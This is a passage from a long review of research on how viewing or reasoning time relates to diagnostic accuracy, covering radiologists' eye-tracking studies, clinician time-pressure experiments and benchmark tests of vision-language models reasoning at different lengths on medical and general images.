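| Left a nodule unreported | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Correctly reported a nodule | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Reported a nodule that was not there | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

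Observers who decided not to report a spot were more likely to be wrong the longer they had looked at it, and they were wrong every time they had looked for more than 3 seconds. Manning and colleagues suggest telling image readers that a feature suspicious enough to hold their attention for more than 2 seconds is probably abnormal.

The longest gazes, however, came before decisions to report something, whether or not a nodule was there. In the 2004 study, radiologists looked at the nodules they reported for about twice as long as at those they missed, and they were more confident about the spots they had looked at for longer. Dwell time seems to reflect how suspicious a spot looks. A radiologist who dismisses a suspicious-looking spot is more likely to be wrong than one who dismisses an ordinary patch of lung, so longer looks could go with more wrong dismissals even if the extra time did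 no harm.

The 3-second rule may also fail outside the laboratory. The 120 test X-rays contained 81 nodules. Patients in a screening programme have far fewer, so readers would examine many more harmless spots for every nodule and would probably look at some of them for more than 3 seconds before correctly dismissing them.

### What readers find early and late

Kundel's *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging* (2007) describes a study in which he and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest images with conditions such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung and lung nodules. The radiologists detected 97% of the abnormalities with unlimited time and 70% when they saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too short to move their eyes around it.

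In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers X-rays for varying lengths of time. The X-rays came from 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people. Kundel reports that the observers detected 30% of the subtle cancers and 70% of the obvious ones in a quarter of a second, and 74% and 98% with unlimited time. Their results after 4 seconds were statistically indistinguishable from those with unlimited time, although a study with four observers could easily miss a small difference.

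The first few seconds of looking help a great deal, especially with subtle cancers, but later seconds help less. *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991) timed ten observers as they read chest X-rays, some with a simulated nodule added. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, the observers found the added nodules at 18 seconds and the patients' own abnormalities at 25 seconds, and they reported false positives at 33 seconds.

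Results were similar for mammograms (breast X-rays). *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* (Nodine and Mello-Thoms, 2002) describes an experiment in which three experienced mammographers and six trainees read 40 cases, half of them with suspicious lesions. The mammographers found 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, and the trainees found 46% within 40 seconds. Searching beyond the early phase revealed few new lesions and raised the risk of error. A gaze of at least a second combined with high confidence was a sign of a true lesion for the mammographers but not for the trainees.

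The order of the reports does not show that judgement deteriorates as a reading goes on. Suppose a reader examines 100 X-rays, each with one nodule. In the first 20 seconds per image, the reader finds 70 nodules and makes 5 false reports. In the next 20 seconds, the reader finds 10 more and makes another 5 false reports. The share of reports that are false rises from 7% (5 of 75) to 33% (5 of 15) because the reader keeps making false reports at the same rate but has already found most of the easy nodules.

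A late report therefore deserves more doubt than an early one. Stopping early is still not a good policy, because the reader in the example would miss 10 nodules to avoid 5 false reports.

### Missing a second abnormality

Berbaum and colleagues found that observers in the 1991 study searched for the same total time whether an image had two lesions, one or none, but were less accurate about the patients' own abnormalities when the image also contained an added nodule. This suggests that they did not miss abnormalities because they stopped looking after finding the first. Longer reading would be an obvious remedy if they had. A later study by another group did find shorter searches on images with several abnormalities, but the result is hard to interpret because its radiologists had at most 30 seconds and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

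Wu and Wolfe cite an eye-tracking study of chest X-rays by Berbaum's group in which very few of these misses were search errors, 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors.

The effect may have changed over the years. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, by Berbaum and Krupinski, repeated the experiment and found that added nodules no longer made readers less accurate at detecting other abnormalities. With nodules added, readers spent the same time inspecting the images but were more reluctant to report other abnormalities, apparently requiring stronger evidence before doing so. The researchers could not say why the effect had changed.

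Experiments with simpler images give more support to the idea that people miss a second target because they stop searching early. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes an experiment in which people who searched for less time after finding a first target missed a second one more often, even after the researchers accounted for how well each person could sustain attention. *Satisfaction of search* reports the same link in a more naturalistic task designed to resemble medical image reading. A longer search might therefore help people who stop early, but radiologists who have already looked at the second abnormality need some other kind of help.

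### Reading time and accuracy in mammography

Saunders and Samei (2006), in *Improving mammographic decision accuracy by incorporating observer ratings with interpretation time*, asked experienced breast radiologists to judge 400 regions of mammograms. A quarter of the regions had no lesion, and the others had simulated benign masses, malignant masses or malignant calcium deposits. Wrong decisions took longer than right ones, both in detecting lesions and in classifying them by type. The researchers then built a model that used reading time to flag cases for review. The radiologists' median accuracy was 13% lower on flagged cases than on the others for detection and 16% lower for classification. Reading time can therefore help identify decisions that need a second look, whatever the reason for the delay.

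The largest of these studies is *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy* (Carney, Bogart and colleagues, 2012). The researchers randomly assigned 119 American radiologists to one of four test sets, each with 109 screening cases and earlier mammograms for comparison. The radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for more tests and rated their confidence. Software timed how long they viewed the images before marking the most significant finding, if there was one. The researchers excluded readings of more than five minutes, which probably included interruptions, and analysed 11,484 readings.

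Among women with cancer, each extra minute of viewing went with a 1.12 times higher probability of a correct recall (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.19). The factor did not depend on confidence. Among women without cancer, each extra minute multiplied the probability of a false alarm by:

- 1.42 when the radiologist was very confident (1.21 to 1.68)
- 1.40 when confident
- 1.38 when neutral
- 1.20 when not confident

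The first three figures are close together, so the main contrast is between readings where the radiologist lacked confidence and all the others. An extra minute is also large compared with the median viewing time for cases with no abnormality, which was 91 seconds.

To see what these factors could mean in practice, suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 5 have cancer. Assume that radiologists recall 80% of the women with cancer and 10% of the others. If every reading took a minute longer, and the factors for very confident readings applied throughout, the results would be:

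| | At the assumed rates | With one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 | 4.0 × 1.12 = 4.5 |
| False alarms | 995 × 0.10 = 99.5 | 99.5 × 1.42 = 141.3 |

The extra minute of reading would be associated with about 0.5 more cancers found and about 42 more false alarms. With the longer readings, about 1 in 33 recalled women would have cancer, compared with about 1 in 26 at the assumed rates.

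The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of organised screening, estimated a sensitivity of about 88% and a false-positive rate of about 5% for the sixtieth case in a batch. With those figures, the extra minute would add about 20 false alarms and still detect about half an additional cancer. In Carney's study, very confident radiologists had only about half as many false alarms as those with neutral confidence, so a starting false-positive rate of 10% is probably too high for them.

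Carney and colleagues conclude that longer viewing goes with a small gain in sensitivity and a much larger rise in false positives. For the women concerned, that is a poor exchange. It does not follow that radiologists were worse at telling cancer from normal tissue in the longer readings, because they may simply have been readier to recall. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of discrimination:

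d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of cancers recalled, F is the proportion of healthy women recalled, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With H at 80% and F at 10%, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. After the extra minute, H is 89.6% and F is 14.2%, so d′ is 1.26 + 1.07 = 2.33. Discrimination would be slightly better, despite more than 40 extra false alarms. But if H started at 50% and F at 5%, d′ would fall very slightly, from 1.64 to 1.62.

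Carney's factors may also not hold in real screening, because between 14% and 28% of the cases in the test sets were cancers, compared with 0.5% in the example. The researchers analysed women with and without cancer separately, so the higher share of cancers does not automatically change the factors. But it can change how radiologists behave, and these radiologists knew that cancer would be more common than usual. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which radiologists missed more cancers when the same cases appeared in their ordinary workload, where cancer was rare, than when half the cases were cancers.

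The healthy women in the test sets were not typical either. The researchers deliberately included some whom radiologists had wrongly recalled in real screening, and their images may have looked unusually suspicious.

### Whether difficult cases explain the pattern

None of the studies that link long readings with error randomly assigned radiologists to read the same images for longer or shorter times. The radiologists in Carney's study chose how long to spend, and they spent longer on cases with significant findings and on cases that left them unsure. Finding something suspicious can itself prolong a reading, because the radiologist then enlarges it and compares it with the earlier mammogram. The researchers adjusted for factors including lesion type and breast density, but not for how subtle each finding was. Case difficulty could therefore explain the whole link between time and false alarms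 in that study. Oestmann and colleagues did assign viewing times, but they compared glimpses with longer looks and found that more time helped.

In their 2004 study, Manning and colleagues tested whether radiologists missed nodules that were hard to detect because they were faint. They calculated how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, contrast, edge sharpness and the variation in brightness within and around it. Missed nodules were not significantly less conspicuous than the others. The researchers suggest that nodules are hard to detect because they resemble normal structures.

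Two kinds of experiment made radiologists look longer without making the images harder. In studies that Van De Luecht and Reed review, radiologists who expected more of the X-rays to be abnormal looked at them for longer but were no more or less accurate. Interruptions lengthened the viewing of CT scans by 8%, with no effect on diagnostic performance. The extra time was a side effect of the expectations or interruptions, and radiologists presumably spent some of it finding their place again after an interruption. Still, if longer viewing in itself made radiologists less accurate, their accuracy would probably have dropped in these experiments, unless the effect was too small to detect.

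The lost-detail explanation accounts poorly for most of these errors, because the radiologists had the image in front of them throughout and often looked directly at the nodule they failed to report. A weak first look and early commitment remain possible explanations, since neither requires the reader to look away. Dwell times cannot distinguish between these two, because a reader who never recognises a nodule may look at it for as long as one who has already decided that it is a blood vessel.

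A second look at the same image can correct some of these errors if the radiologist is shown where to look. Krupinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer circled the areas where a radiologist's gaze had rested for more than a second. Compared with a second look without circles, this raised true reports by 20% and cut false ones by 27%. The radiologists evidently knew enough to recognise some of the tumours they had missed. In a later study, Krupinski and colleagues circled likely locations without using gaze records, and performance rose by 21%. The benefit may therefore have come from separating a small area from its distracting surroundings rather than from telling radiologists where they had looked. Wu and Wolfe note that feedback about eye movements has not helped in some other search tasks.

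## Experiments in which clinicians were told to think longer or given a misleading history

Radiologists who set their own pace spend longer on difficult images, so their reading times alone cannot show whether the extra time does harm. Experimenters can separate time from difficulty by giving everyone the same cases and telling some to hurry and others to be careful. They can also give no instructions about pace and instead change what clinicians expect to find, for example with a patient history that suggests the wrong disease.

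### Instructions to be quick or careful

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 internal medicine cases on a computer to second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group averaged 69 seconds a case and got 44.5% right. The careful group averaged 89 seconds and got 45.0% right, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer on average than correct ones.

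If longer thinking had caused the errors, the careful group should have done worse, because it spent 20 more seconds on each case. Difficulty alone can make wrong answers take 17 seconds longer than right ones. Suppose residents spend 57 seconds on each of ten easy cases and get eight right, then spend 81 seconds on each of ten hard cases and get one right. They average 69 seconds per case, their accuracy is 45%, and their wrong answers take 17 seconds longer than their right ones, even if spending more or less time would not have changed any answer.

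The weakness of this trial is that the two groups came from successive years. If the 2011 residents happened to be less able, careful thinking may have helped them catch up. *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (Monteiro, 2013) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The fast group had about 30 minutes for 20 cases, saw a running timer, and had to imagine a busy emergency department. The slow group had 45 minutes and was told to consider all the data. The fast group averaged 55 seconds a case and the slow group 73. Residents scored 43% under both sets of instructions, and emergency physicians scored 70% when fast and 71% when slow. Monteiro calculated that the experiment was large enough to detect a 4% difference in accuracy.

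Experience made a much bigger difference than the instructions did. The emergency physicians were 27 percentage points more accurate than the residents and 11 seconds faster per case. The setting may explain part of their lead, because they worked at home or in another place they chose, while the residents had just sat a licensing examination.

All these cases were presented as text. Monteiro's participants could read the text for as long as they wanted before opening the page for entering a diagnosis, but could not go back to it afterward, so they had the evidence in front of them while they thought. The text also reported test results that a doctor might otherwise have had to spot in an image, so the experiments are a better test of how doctors interpret findings than of how they notice them.

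### Slow and fast diagnoses by the same doctor

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) had 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States diagnose eight written cases each. The residents averaged 115 seconds when they were right and 129 seconds when they were wrong. The study compared each resident's right diagnoses with the same resident's wrong ones, so better doctors being faster does not explain the difference.

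Difficulty probably explains most of the gap. The residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex, and they were about 12 points less confident in their wrong diagnoses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty fully explains the gap, because the residents were poor judges of their own performance. Residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the others. But that comparison is between residents, and someone who is generally overconfident can still tell which of eight cases is the hardest.

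### Residents who chose what to reconsider

A doctor who slows down on every case spends much of the extra time on diagnoses that were already right. Reconsidering only the doubtful ones would be more efficient, if doctors can tell which those are. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 written cases quickly and then go through them again, keeping or changing each diagnosis. The residents could reconsider in any way they liked, whereas structured reflection requires doctors to list the evidence for and against each possibility.

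The participants spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. They changed 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%). If partly correct diagnoses are counted as wrong, 16 went from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, which raised the number of correct diagnoses from 309 (41.5%) to 322 (43.2%).

The residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, the diagnoses they kept averaged 1.25, while those they changed averaged 0.64 before the change and 0.90 after it. But 420 diagnoses were wrong or only partly right both times. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the residents lacked the knowledge to recognise these mistakes. Residents who knew the answer had mostly given it at once, and the others had little to gain from thinking again.

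The experiment also included a small test of re-examination, in which a random half of the residents could reread the full case while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and photograph. Residents with the full case made more changes (38 against 22) but were no more accurate. The lost-detail explanation predicts that rereading helps. However, a comparison based on 60 changes could easily miss a benefit, and 17 seconds is too short to reread a case properly.

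Reconsidering answers had a similar effect in a real examination. When 500 American residents sat a certification examination in internal medicine in 2010, they changed 12% of their answers to diagnosis questions. A change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as the reverse, except when less able residents answered complex questions. Residents who spent more time on their first answers to difficult questions also tended to get more of them right, even after the researchers adjusted for ability. The questions were multiple-choice, so residents might have recognised a correct diagnosis that they could not have produced unaided.

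### When faster reading does harm

Some experiments did find that haste makes doctors less accurate. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 42 residents at three Saudi hospitals into two groups and gave them eight written cases. After each case, one group received a message that they were behind schedule. These residents averaged 96 seconds a case and an accuracy score of 0.33. The others averaged 152 seconds and a score of 0.51.

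The hurried residents in Saudi Arabia spent more time on each case than the careful residents in Canada. The cases were different, so the times are not directly comparable, but time pressure may have done harm in ways other than reducing the time spent. In *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (2018), residents under time pressure reported more stress and came up with fewer possible diagnoses. But *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (2016) found that case complexity had a large effect on accuracy and found no effect of time pressure.

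The evidence on images comes from a pilot experiment with CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. After their normal pace was measured, five radiologists each read 12 scans at that pace and 12 others, of similar complexity, at twice the speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when they hurried. Treating the readings as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 30 percentage points for the difference. Reading faster probably does increase major misses, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

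The experiments differ in how much time the faster readers saved:

| Experiment | Time saved per case | Result at the slower pace | Result at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, written cases | 22% | 45.0% correct | 44.5% correct |
| Monteiro, written cases, residents and emergency physicians | 25% | 43% and 71% correct | 43% and 70% correct |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, written cases | 37% | Score of 0.51 | Score of 0.33 |
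| Five radiologists, CT scans | 50% | 90% without a major miss | 73% without a major miss |

Accuracy held up when readers saved about a quarter of their time and fell when they saved more than a third. Four experiments with different cases and different kinds of pressure cannot establish where the danger begins. Still, "too fast is worse than normal" and "longer than normal is no better" are compatible if accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off. A simple curve of this shape is

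A(t) = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−2.96t))

where A is the share of scans read without a major miss and t is reading time, with normal time equal to 1. The two constants make the curve pass through the CT results, 73% at half the normal time and 90% at the normal time. It then gives 93% with a quarter more time and 95% with double the time. Halving the time costs 17 points, but adding a quarter gains only about 3, which an experiment with five radiologists would be very unlikely to detect. The shape is an assumption, and the curve ignores false alarms, which became more common with longer viewing in Carney's mammography study.

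Extra time probably stops improving accuracy sooner on written cases than on CT scans. Once a doctor has read the page, there is no more evidence to find, and further progress depends on what the doctor knows. A CT scan has many slices, and a radiologist working at double speed may not look properly at some of them.

### Speed and expectation in judging single cells

Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) tested time pressure and expectation in the same task in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*. They asked 37 students and 19 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from cells and tissue, whether pictures of single white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells associated with acute leukaemia. Participants had up to 5 seconds per picture in some blocks and 1 second in others. The table shows how well they distinguished blasts from other cells, measured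 by d′, which was introduced above for mammography.

| Group | Up to 5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Less experienced pathologists | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| More experienced pathologists | 2.73 | 2.50 |

Only the students' decline was statistically significant. But the pathologists' scores fell by at least as much, and each group of pathologists had ten or fewer people, so the experiment cannot show that expertise protects against haste.

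In other blocks, the researchers studied expectation by showing a red dot before half of the pictures. Participants knew that the dot meant a blast was likely and that it was correct 65% of the time. The dot did not reduce anyone's ability to tell the cells apart.

Trueblood and colleagues analysed the answers and response times with the diffusion decision model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, each of which triggers one of the answers. If the person starts midway between the limits, a simple version of the model gives

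P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ad/s²))

In this equation, a is the distance between the limits, d is the average rate at which evidence builds up towards the right answer, and s is the amount of noise. Time pressure mainly reduced a, so both students and pathologists decided on less evidence. The red dot moved the starting point slightly towards "blast" in both groups, which is a reasonable response to a cue that is usually right.

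According to the formula, more caution can raise accuracy, leave it unchanged or lower it. If ad/s² is 1, the person is right 73% of the time, and doubling the distance between the limits raises this to 88%. If the person does not know which features distinguish the cells, d is zero and accuracy stays at 50% however long they look. If the person has learned a feature the wrong way round, d is negative, and the same doubling reduces accuracy from 27% to 12%. The model describes choices that take a few seconds, so it is only an analogy for a diagnosis that takes two minutes.

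In the model, a head start like the one from the red dot matters less when a person waits for more evidence. The distortion that Kostopoulou and colleagues found in physicians would be harder to overcome by waiting. A physician who interprets each new detail in favour of the leading diagnosis changes d, so gathering more details does not cancel the error.

### A history that points to the wrong diagnosis

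Sibbald and Cavalcanti (2011), in *The biasing effect of clinical history on physical examination diagnostic accuracy*, studied a much stronger expectation than a red dot. They gave 180 residents a short patient history that made one heart condition the most probable. Each resident then examined a simulator that reproduced the physical signs of heart disease. The researchers randomly assigned the residents to three groups:

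- For one group, the signs matched the history, and 75% of the residents made the right diagnosis.
- For another, the signs came from a different but plausible condition and included some that the history gave no reason to expect. In this group, 31% were right.
- For the remaining group, the signs also came from a different condition, but the only clue was that some expected signs were missing. Only 2% were right.

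Only 33% of the 115 residents who got the diagnosis wrong had stuck with their original hypothesis. When the patient did not match the history, most residents gave up the diagnosis the history suggested, but most of those who did then settled on another wrong one. Sibbald and Cavalcanti conclude that overcoming a misleading history may take two separate steps, rejecting the wrong diagnosis and finding the right one. Advice to question a first impression helps only with the first step.

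The residents named an average of 12 findings each, and only 58% of these were correct. About five of the 12 were ungrounded claims about what they had heard or felt. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, so a misleading history did not make residents report more false signs overall, although it may have changed which ones they reported. The residents whose history matched the signs made the right diagnosis 75% of the time, even though their findings were no more accurate than the other groups', so they probably owed much of their success to the history.

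No group examined the mismatched signs without a misleading history. Some of those conditions may have been hard to diagnose anyway, so the misleading history may have had less effect than the results suggest.

### How the four explanations fare

Case difficulty best explains why wrong diagnoses took longer. The same doctor took longer on wrong diagnoses than on correct ones, but instructions that made doctors spend longer on every case did not make them less accurate. These instructions added only about 20 seconds per case, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of much longer deliberation.

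The experiments also support the weak-first-look explanation, at least where the weakness is a lack of knowledge. This explanation fits the large gap between emergency physicians and residents, the hundreds of wrong diagnoses that remained after a second look, and the residents who rejected a misleading history but could not replace it. The experiments do not show that longer thinking makes a weak first look worse, since accuracy did not fall in the slower groups.

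Early commitment remains a plausible cause of some errors, including those of the residents who kept the diagnosis that the history suggested. It is less clear whether committing early makes people think longer. Staal and colleagues tried to bias their residents by first showing them similar-looking cases of other diseases. The attempt failed overall, but residents who gave one of the suggested wrong diagnoses took 115 seconds, the same as for correct diagnoses. Other errors took 136 seconds. This difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance, but it fits the evidence from medical students that people who commit early may also finish early.

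The lost-detail explanation remains almost untested, because doctors in most of these experiments could consult the evidence until they were ready to answer. Researchers could test it better by taking the case or scan away, varying how long doctors think before they answer, and then asking about details missing from their notes.

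## Model accuracy with more and with less reasoning

In the clinical experiments, the instructions changed doctors' thinking time by about 20 seconds a case. Researchers can vary a model's deliberation far more. For the same image and question, they can make it answer at once, stop it partway through its reasoning trace, or keep it going after it would have finished.

Most of these experiments used open models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leading commercial models are much larger, and extra reasoning affects some larger and newer models quite differently.

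### Reasoning models and the models they came from

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the model they were all built from, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that mainly test perception. Every reasoning model, whether it had 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, did worse overall than the original. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

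Developers trained some of the eight models with reinforcement learning alone, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained the others to imitate written reasoning first, then used reinforcement learning. On four of the benchmarks, the original model scored highest, followed by the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, then those with both kinds of training.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of writing a trace from the effect of the training. A model trained mainly on mathematics might get worse at reading images, even when it writes nothing before its answer. To isolate the effect of the trace, researchers have to use the same model and change only how much it writes.

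### Longer and shorter traces from the same model

Liu and colleagues controlled the length of traces in three ways:

- They limited the number of tokens that the model could spend on reasoning.
- They stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait", which prompted it to continue.
- They changed the model's internal state while it wrote, pushing it towards the state typical of long traces or of short ones.

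For the last method, they averaged the internal states over a set of long traces and over a set of short ones, and then added a multiple of the difference at each layer of the model:

S′ = S + α(S_long − S_short)

Here S is the original state and α is a number between −0.15 and 0.15. A larger α gives a longer trace.

Liu and colleagues applied these methods to five reasoning models and six benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the traces grew longer. The best length depended on the task. Models benefited from longer traces on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but did best with short or moderate ones on MMHalu, which tests for ungrounded claims. The researchers varied length only up to about 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception tasks, so accuracy on perception began to fall within a few paragraphs of text.

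Changing the internal state may affect more than trace length. Models tend to write long traces on hard questions, so the difference between long and short traces may also reflect how a model responds to difficulty. The other two methods don't have this weakness and produced the same general pattern.

The researchers also kept the format of a reasoning trace but left it empty. Accuracy on both reasoning and perception tasks fell well below its level with traces of normal length. If the words in the trace had caused all of the loss in perception, removing them should have brought perception back towards that of the original model, so some of the loss probably came from the training. But an empty trace is unfamiliar to a model that has learned to reason before every answer, and that alone could make it less accurate.

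### A measure of the balance between reasoning and perception

Since the best length differs between tasks, a test at a single length can make a model look better or worse than it is. Liu and colleagues proposed a measure called RH-AUC, which combines results from several lengths. They test a model at each length, rescale its reasoning and perception scores to run from 0 to 1, and put the lengths in order of reasoning score. RH-AUC is the area under the resulting curve:

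RH-AUC = Σᵢ ½ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

R is the rescaled reasoning score and H the rescaled perception score, with the model's own lowest score on each set to 0 and its highest to 1. Suppose a model gets 40% of reasoning questions and 60% of perception questions right with short traces, 48% and 64% with medium ones, and 50% and 56% with long ones. Its rescaled reasoning scores are 0, 0.8 and 1, and its rescaled perception scores are 0.5, 1 and 0. RH-AUC is then ½ × 0.8 × 1.5 + ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. The model's perception score rises as its reasoning score gains the first 8 percentage points, and falls only as it gains the last 2.

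To calculate the measure, the researchers put together RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing benchmarks. For open perception questions, the model GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 6, and the researchers counted anything below 3 as a hallucination. These are three of the nine models they tested, all with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Perception accuracy | Trace length, perception | Reasoning accuracy | Trace length, reasoning | RH-AUC |
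|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 262 | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 435 | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 460 | 0.54 |

OpenVLThinker was less accurate than ThinkLite-VL on both kinds of question but had a higher RH-AUC, possibly because of the rescaling. If each model's scores are rescaled from 0 to 1 over its own range, as in the example, a model that scores ten points lower than another on everything gets the same RH-AUC. RH-AUC measures how one ability changes with the other, so it is a poor guide to which model to use.

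Among the six models with 7 billion parameters, the two that wrote the most on perception questions were the least accurate on them. But they were also the only ones trained to imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning, so either that training or the length could explain their lower accuracy.

### Stopping a model partway

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, measured how accuracy changes as a model reasons. They interrupted the usual traces of three reasoning models at commas, full stops or line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Over four benchmarks, accuracy rose considerably during the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. The fall was clearest on MMStar and HallusionBench, which contain detailed photographs and images that are easy to misread. Accuracy there ended more than 2 percentage points below its peak, which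 cancelled nearly all the benefit of reasoning. The models would have done better to stop earlier, but their full reasoning left them little or no less accurate than answering directly.

The researchers then had GPT-5 classify the mistakes that one model, Vision-R1, made after full reasoning. It attributed 55% to perception, 33% to logic and the rest to knowledge. The 55% is not directly comparable to the 60–80% of radiology errors that reviewers call perceptual, because the categories differ. Tian and colleagues count any misreading of the image as perceptual, including a chart value that the model noticed but got wrong. Reviewers would class the same mistake by a radiologist as cognitive.

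In well over half of the perception errors, the model had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point. Tian and colleagues warn that this is a loose measure of how often reasoning spoils a correct perception. A model that guesses afresh among four options each time has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being right at least once in four stops. The figure also leaves out questions that the model got wrong early and right later. Overall accuracy, which reflects changes in both directions, fell by only a couple of points.

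In a talk on *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian gave two examples. The first used a photograph of four white cats. The model said six when it answered directly, four when the researchers stopped it after it had described two of the cats, and five when it finished its trace, which described five cats. In the second, the model had to add up three profits from a chart, and it gave the correct total after listing the figures for only one industry. It could not have worked out either correct answer from its trace alone. It must have used the image directly or been lucky, and two selected examples are not enough to tell which.

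The lost-detail explanation would account for this pattern if the model relied on the image early on and on its own list later. But it doesn't explain the fifth cat, which the model added to the list, so the model also misread the image during its reasoning.

### Step-by-step prompts on medical images

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* compares direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in the same model, using different prompts. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on five medical benchmarks. Average accuracy was lower with reasoning in every model:

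| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and made almost no difference in the other. The drops varied in size. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, fell from 55.5% to 41.3% on PMC-VQA but lost an average of 2.8 points on the other four benchmarks.

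Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks, including science diagrams and mathematics with pictures. Reasoning improved its accuracy on all of them. They attribute the difference to the signs of disease in medical images, which are subtle and easy to misread.

The prompts may explain part of the gap, however. The prompt for direct answers was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The prompt for reasoning included instructions to think step by step and put the final answer in a box, but no instruction to keep the answer short. If the correct answer is "left lung" and the model writes "the lower lobe of the left lung", a strict scoring program may mark it wrong even though the model read the scan correctly. Medical models are especially likely to be affected if they were trained to give short answers to this kind of question. The two medical models did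 lose the most accuracy, although Wu and colleagues suggest another reason for Hulu-Med's loss, which is that its direct answers rely heavily on expectations learned from medical text.

Answer format cannot fully explain the accuracy gaps. The help with the image, described earlier, closed InternVL3's gap on one benchmark, even though the prompts still differed and a penalty for long answers should have remained. Hulu-Med still had a gap with the same help, and format could be one cause. A cleaner experiment would ask for a single word or phrase in both conditions and vary only the reasoning before it.

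Some of the commercial models reason internally before they write anything visible, so they may have reasoned even when prompted for a one-word answer.

### Turning thinking on and off

Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off without changing the prompt. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Seed1.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the mode on and off. The models answered 2,245 questions about radiology images from the VQA-RAD collection and wrote captions for 2,000 other images. The researchers scored the captions on their medical concepts and overall meaning.

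In Hong and colleagues' study, thinking made little difference to the answers. Only Gemini's answers to open questions got worse, by 1.28% of the original score. Thinking helped slightly more with captions. Wu and colleagues also used VQA-RAD, where a step-by-step prompt lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by 4.2 points. The two studies used different versions of Gemini, but the contrast suggests that the prompts or the scoring contributed to the larger drop. Hong and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers to open questions and told it to accept answers with the same meaning in different words.

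Thinking also made the models less consistent. Hong and colleagues asked the yes/no questions three times and counted how often all three answers matched. This rate fell by 8.8% in Gemini and 0.84% in Seed1.5-VL. If average accuracy barely changes while individual answers vary more, thinking must be correcting some answers and making about as many others wrong.

### Raising the effort on hard cases

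Some models let users set the level of reasoning effort. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave GPT-5 images from 50 difficult cases and asked for a single diagnosis for each. It scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high. The average response took 10 seconds at low effort and 66 at high. In a separate test through its ordinary website, GPT-5 scored 30%, compared with 45% for radiologists in training and 83% for qualified radiologists.

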